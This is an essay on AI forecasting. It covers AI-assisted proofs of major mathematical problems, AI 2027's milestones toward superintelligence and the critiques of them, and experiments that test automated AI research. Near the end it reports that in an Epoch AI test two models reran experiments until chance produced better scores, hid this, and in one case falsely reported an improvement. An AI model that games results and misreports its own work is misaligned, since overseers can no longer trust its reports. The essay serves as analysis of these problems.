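*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Metaculus's central estimate for when someone would resolve the hypothesis was 2035 only days before Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. Mowshowitz adds that the estimate was in the 2040s in July. Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. When asked about a 40-day window, Claude itself gave a 0.05% probability that the hypothesis would be resolved.

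Mowshowitz thinks it slightly unfair to treat 2035 as a live prediction, because many forecasters do not update their numbers. He assumes that they really expected the result somewhat earlier, but nowhere near as early as 2026. That seems right. Anyone watching had about six weeks' warning. OpenAI had released its proof of a weakened version of the hypothesis on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that experts had worked through the proof, and one of them called the implications "staggering". Alpöge's own timeline of the work starts with another OpenAI result, also announced on 6 October, and ends on 16 November. A forecaster who checked the site every month could easily have missed this warning.

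In February 2026, traders in a small Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, put the chance of no proof at 75%, of a proof by people and AI together at 20%, and of a proof by AI alone at 3%. Although they thought a proof unlikely, they correctly judged collaboration by far the most likely way to get one. Because Alpöge guided Claude, the proof does not meet the "independently" condition.

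The shock then changed other forecasts considerably. Within a week, Mowshowitz reports, the price of a real-money market on someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is another Millennium problem, about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

### When does a solved problem count as solved?

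Mathematicians were sure of the Riemann proof within a day, but a forecasting question that requires peer review may stay open for years. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which is more than any referee can read.

Mathematicians instead ran checks that were in some ways stricter than refereeing. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that, besides the checking of individual steps, experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly this statement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately ran all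 175,187 files through Lean's core checker without an error. He also confirmed a version that Alpöge and Claude had cut to 76,000 lines by 25 November.

A checker confirms that a theorem is true without explaining why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. On 6 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reported that formal verification alone does not satisfy the prize rules, which also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

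Whether the 2026 proofs can settle each of these questions depends on its wording. Navier–Stokes was the next Millennium problem to be solved, and AI solved it, so on an ordinary reading the answer to isinlor's question is yes. Manifold's traders required that people add no mathematical insights, which the Navier–Stokes proof probably satisfies. But they also required either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the Clay Institute accepts, and OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, which leaves journal publication. The Metaculus question about an AI "operating independently" requires journal publication.

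Even if refereeing the Navier–Stokes proof takes three years, the Metaculus question will resolve before 2030. Forecasters gave that period only a 39% chance, and they made their forecast worse during 2025 by lowering it to 27%.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) makes it unlikely that forecasters were just unlucky with two exceptional problems. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. At AI Impacts' historical rate, about a third of a problem would be resolved in six months, so the actual pace was roughly 90 times as fast. The two lists of problems differ, and the six-month burst may not last, but no plausible correction would bring that multiple close to three.

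Among the top 300 problems in the count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the common suspicion that AI mostly searches for counterexamples, which can take less insight than a general proof. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share of counterexamples, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. They also record that OpenAI withdrew three of the release's proofs and repaired 14 within days, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. The count does not measure autonomy, since it includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance.

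### Discoveries outside mathematics

People argued about who deserved credit for the mathematical proofs, but Lean had settled whether they were correct. Other sciences have no equivalent. RAND, a policy research organisation, argued in 2025 that experts would dispute what counts as an AI discovery, and they soon did in a case in biology.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought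 it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

The complaint closely resembles Buckmaster's, but this time the importance of the result was also uncertain, because in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. A forecasting question about "a major biological discovery by AI" would have needed rules for unpublished rival work, human guidance and findings whose value emerges later. I doubt anyone could have written all of those rules in advance.

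Forecasts of Nobel-level discoveries have the same weakness. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports surveys from August in which 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded, and 39% of American adults, expected AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they mainly disagreed about how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff deserve to be taken seriously because they know more about unreleased models, but they also work for a company that profits from such expectations. Both groups answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Neither forecast will be easy to score, because an AI could be capable of a discovery without making one, and Nobel committees often wait decades to reward a discovery. A panel of judges like the one in Brundage and Marcus's bet would also have to decide whether the proof of the Riemann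 hypothesis counts, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

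## When did AI 2027 expect automated researchers, and how have the dates moved?

An AI that is good at AI research can help build a better successor. The best-known forecast based on this idea is AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. In the scenario, progress becomes extremely fast once companies have automated researchers, meaning AIs that can do the whole job of a top human AI researcher, including choosing what to try.

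According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the start of the rapid progress was 2027 when the project began in summer 2024, but 2028 by the time of publication. The other authors had later medians. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year.

### The chain of milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers. Using 5% of its computing power, a company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best human coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all the work of AI research, so it is AI 2027's version of an automated researcher. A superintelligent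 AI researcher surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, measured in doublings of ability. An artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Each milestone has an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI methods improve with AI help than without it.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) |
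|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

At a multiplier of 5, a year of progress in methods takes 12/5 = 2.4 months. The supply of computing power does not speed up in the same way, because companies need a long time to design and manufacture better chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to growth in the computing used for training. If that half continues at its old pace and the other half goes five times as fast, AI as a whole improves 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 times as fast.

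The last column of the table shows how much the forecast depends on the multipliers. Four years of human work would take almost ten months at a constant multiplier of 5 and about two months at 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise gradually from 5 to 25, and their simulation gives a median of about four months. The later steps are much more speculative. Their 80% range for the 95-year step is 2.4 to a million years, and their range for the date of superintelligence is June 2027 to beyond 2100.

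### Does faster coding speed up research?

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would speed up coding about 100-fold but progress in methods only fivefold. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. If coding takes up a share f of the work and nothing else changes, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/100).

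The factor is just under 2 if coding is half of the work. Coding would have to be 81% of the work for the factor to reach 5.

AI 2027 justifies the factor of 5 by assuming that researchers would reorganise their work around code that takes little effort to produce. A company could give all its computing power to its most important project for a while, since the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times), waste less computing on bugs (1.2 to 2 times) and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5 times). AI 2027 subtracts a little because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The combined estimate is 5.8, which it rounds down to 5 and describes as a guess.

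Critics argue that experiments, computing power and research judgement limit progress more than coding does. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that if this other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. A company may therefore write many times more code without doing research many times faster. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

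The evidence on how much computing power limits research speed is thin. To estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies. They infer that researchers who worked 30 times as fast with the same computers would make progress about seven times as fast. The original 60% would imply roughly 14 times as fast. If progress were proportional to computing power, there would be no speed-up.

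AI 2027 then adjusts the 7 for the larger number of AI researchers, their higher ability and their lack of diversity, and gets 26. A second method, based on a survey of five people, gives 24. A third, the same kind of breakdown used for the superhuman coder, gives 417. AI 2027 rejects this as too high and admits that the result is a reason to lower the coder's multiplier too.

AI 2027 has a stronger answer to the argument about judgement. It accepts that judgement is harder to automate than coding, which is why its first multiplier is only 5. But if good judgement is what limits research, an AI with better judgement than any person would remove the limit. In AI 2027's survey of eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median estimate was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median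 one. So the objection mainly applies to the first step in the chain, unless AI's judgement stops improving near the human level.

### How the authors dated the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods in *Timelines Forecast*. The first extended a trend METR had found in the length of tasks AI can complete. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months.

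Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work on tasks like METR's. That is about 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting value, and takes 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these last 73 months and end in April 2031. But Lifland also gave a 45% probability to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take

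4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

so 16.3 doublings take only 37 months and end in April 2028. Jurkovic thought that a horizon of about 250 hours would be enough, which takes ten doublings and gives December 2028 or August 2027. The full simulation also allowed AI to speed up research along the way, and both authors' medians came out in 2027.

Their second method starts by fitting an S-shaped curve to past AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks that people had worked on for up to eight hours. From this they expected AI to match the best people in 2026. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close the gaps between that point and real work at an AI company. The gaps included large codebases, vague instructions with no tests to check the result, several interacting projects, and cost. Lifland's medians for the gaps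 add up to about 43 months, Jurkovic's to 33, and those of professional forecasters from FutureSearch to 75. With AI speeding up the work, the model's median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

The final forecasts were later than most of these results because they allowed for things the models left out. Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's 2030 and FutureSearch's 2033.

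### titotal's critique

In 2025 a blogger called titotal published a detailed critique of both methods, including the accelerating curve. Under the curve's formula, the doublings can never take more than 45 months in total, however many are needed, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon by December 2028 from any starting point. If the best model of March 2025 had been able to do only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, Lifland's date on this curve would have moved by only five months. The forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today, so it isn't really an extrapolation from the data.

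Lifland and Jurkovic had given a reason to expect acceleration. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two, since someone who can manage a month-long project already has most of the necessary skills. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time. As they acknowledged, it also may not apply to AI, because models had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

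The AI 2027 team conceded several of titotal's other points. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not closely represent their model's typical results, and that they had guessed the maximum RE-Bench score, though they still thought this better than fitting no curve. They dropped one argument for acceleration and accepted that they should perhaps leave out RE-Bench. In December 2025 they disclosed a bug in their code that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In their example, the speedup multiplier halfway to that milestone should have been 1.87 but came out as 3.06. The bug shifted the model's median by about nine months.

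By August 2026 the group itself was making the central criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and people who disagree about the acceleration get vastly different dates.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The table shows how the authors' own dates moved. From December 2025, the authors mostly forecast the "automated coder" milestone, which is reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

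| When | Milestone | Estimate | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Start of rapid AI-driven progress | Kokotajlo: 2027 | Median |
| April 2025 | Start of rapid AI-driven progress | Kokotajlo: 2028 | Median |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Scenario date |
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | Scenario date |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic: 2028; Lifland: 2030 | Medians |
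| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: 2029 and 2030 | Medians of his two revised models |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | Medians |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | Medians |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Medians |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: end of 2028 | Median |
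| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: probably 2027 | Year they think likely |

In 2025, the dates from the group's models moved later by more than its members' own forecasts did. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 31 December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Lifland's own median moved by about two years, from 2030 to early 2032, even though the new milestone was easier. His forecast moved less because he had never fully trusted the first model.

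The dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028, and AI Productivity (2026) reports a similar change by Lifland. One reason was a new version of METR's time-horizon tests. In August, AI Futures Project added a method that relies less on the shape of a curve. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

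The present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4. This uncertainty affects the forecast date less than one might expect. An uplift of 1.2 would put it in May 2029, and an uplift of 4 in about September 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their group's scenario and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. That average included measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. They estimated that uplift, the quantity that matters most for automated research, was at only 17% of its predicted level.

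### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecast sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They now describe this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

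The main reason was a METR investigation at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening.

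If computing power still accounts for half of progress, a factor of 1.7 overall implies a multiplier of about 2.4 for methods, roughly half of what the scenario assumes for a superhuman coder. That would be a large effect, but METR's estimate of 1.7 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument.

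Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Running their own model and keeping only the results that matched the 1.7 gave February 2027. These methods agree fairly well, but most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own reports, so they are not independent confirmation. The February 2027 date also relies on a model that had just failed badly, and they could not say with confidence why.

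Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argued that people should have revised their views months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic had said only that it might soon cross it.

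### A panel that expects decades

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone, when AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast among experts was 2050. Among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, it was 2047.

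Part of the gap exists because the two groups forecast different milestones. An AI could replace AI researchers and still be worse than a good lawyer or therapist, and a single difficult occupation would be enough to delay the panel's milestone. The panel also answered in April and May, before that year's most famous mathematical proofs and METR's report. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap, because Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is in most respects harder than the panel's, yet they think AI could meet it about twenty years sooner. The two groups also disagree about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else.

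### Can AI do the research yet?

Of several 2026 experiments that directly tested parts of an AI researcher's job, the one described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) came closest to testing the whole job. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. It compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, though the model reported that it had. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and they hid or barely mentioned this in their write-ups.

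The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded, and many human researchers would also have failed with the same budget. But this is a weaker excuse for newer models, which apparently recalled the human paper and so already had the idea, yet still could not carry it out well enough to fully match the paper.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published results on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original studies rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can do all the engineering and still not produce research that specialists accept.

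*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgement separately and got a very different result. On eight open-ended tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This fits poorly with AI 2027's order of events, in which coding comes before judgement. However, choosing the next experiment on an assigned task is easier than deciding which problem deserves months of work.

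Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate measures how work is divided under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. If that 26% took people no time and AI did not help with the rest, people would finish the work 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A larger speed-up would require AI to help substantially with the work people still lead, or to do the work better than people would have.

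These results can all be true because a supervised AI can be useful without being reliable. Anthropic's researchers can give Claude the tasks it does well, discard its failures and catch a misleading write-up before anyone builds on it. Nobody did this in Epoch AI's test, so one bad decision or inflated result could ruin the whole project. A superhuman AI researcher would have to check its own work, and the models in Epoch AI's test misreported their own results.
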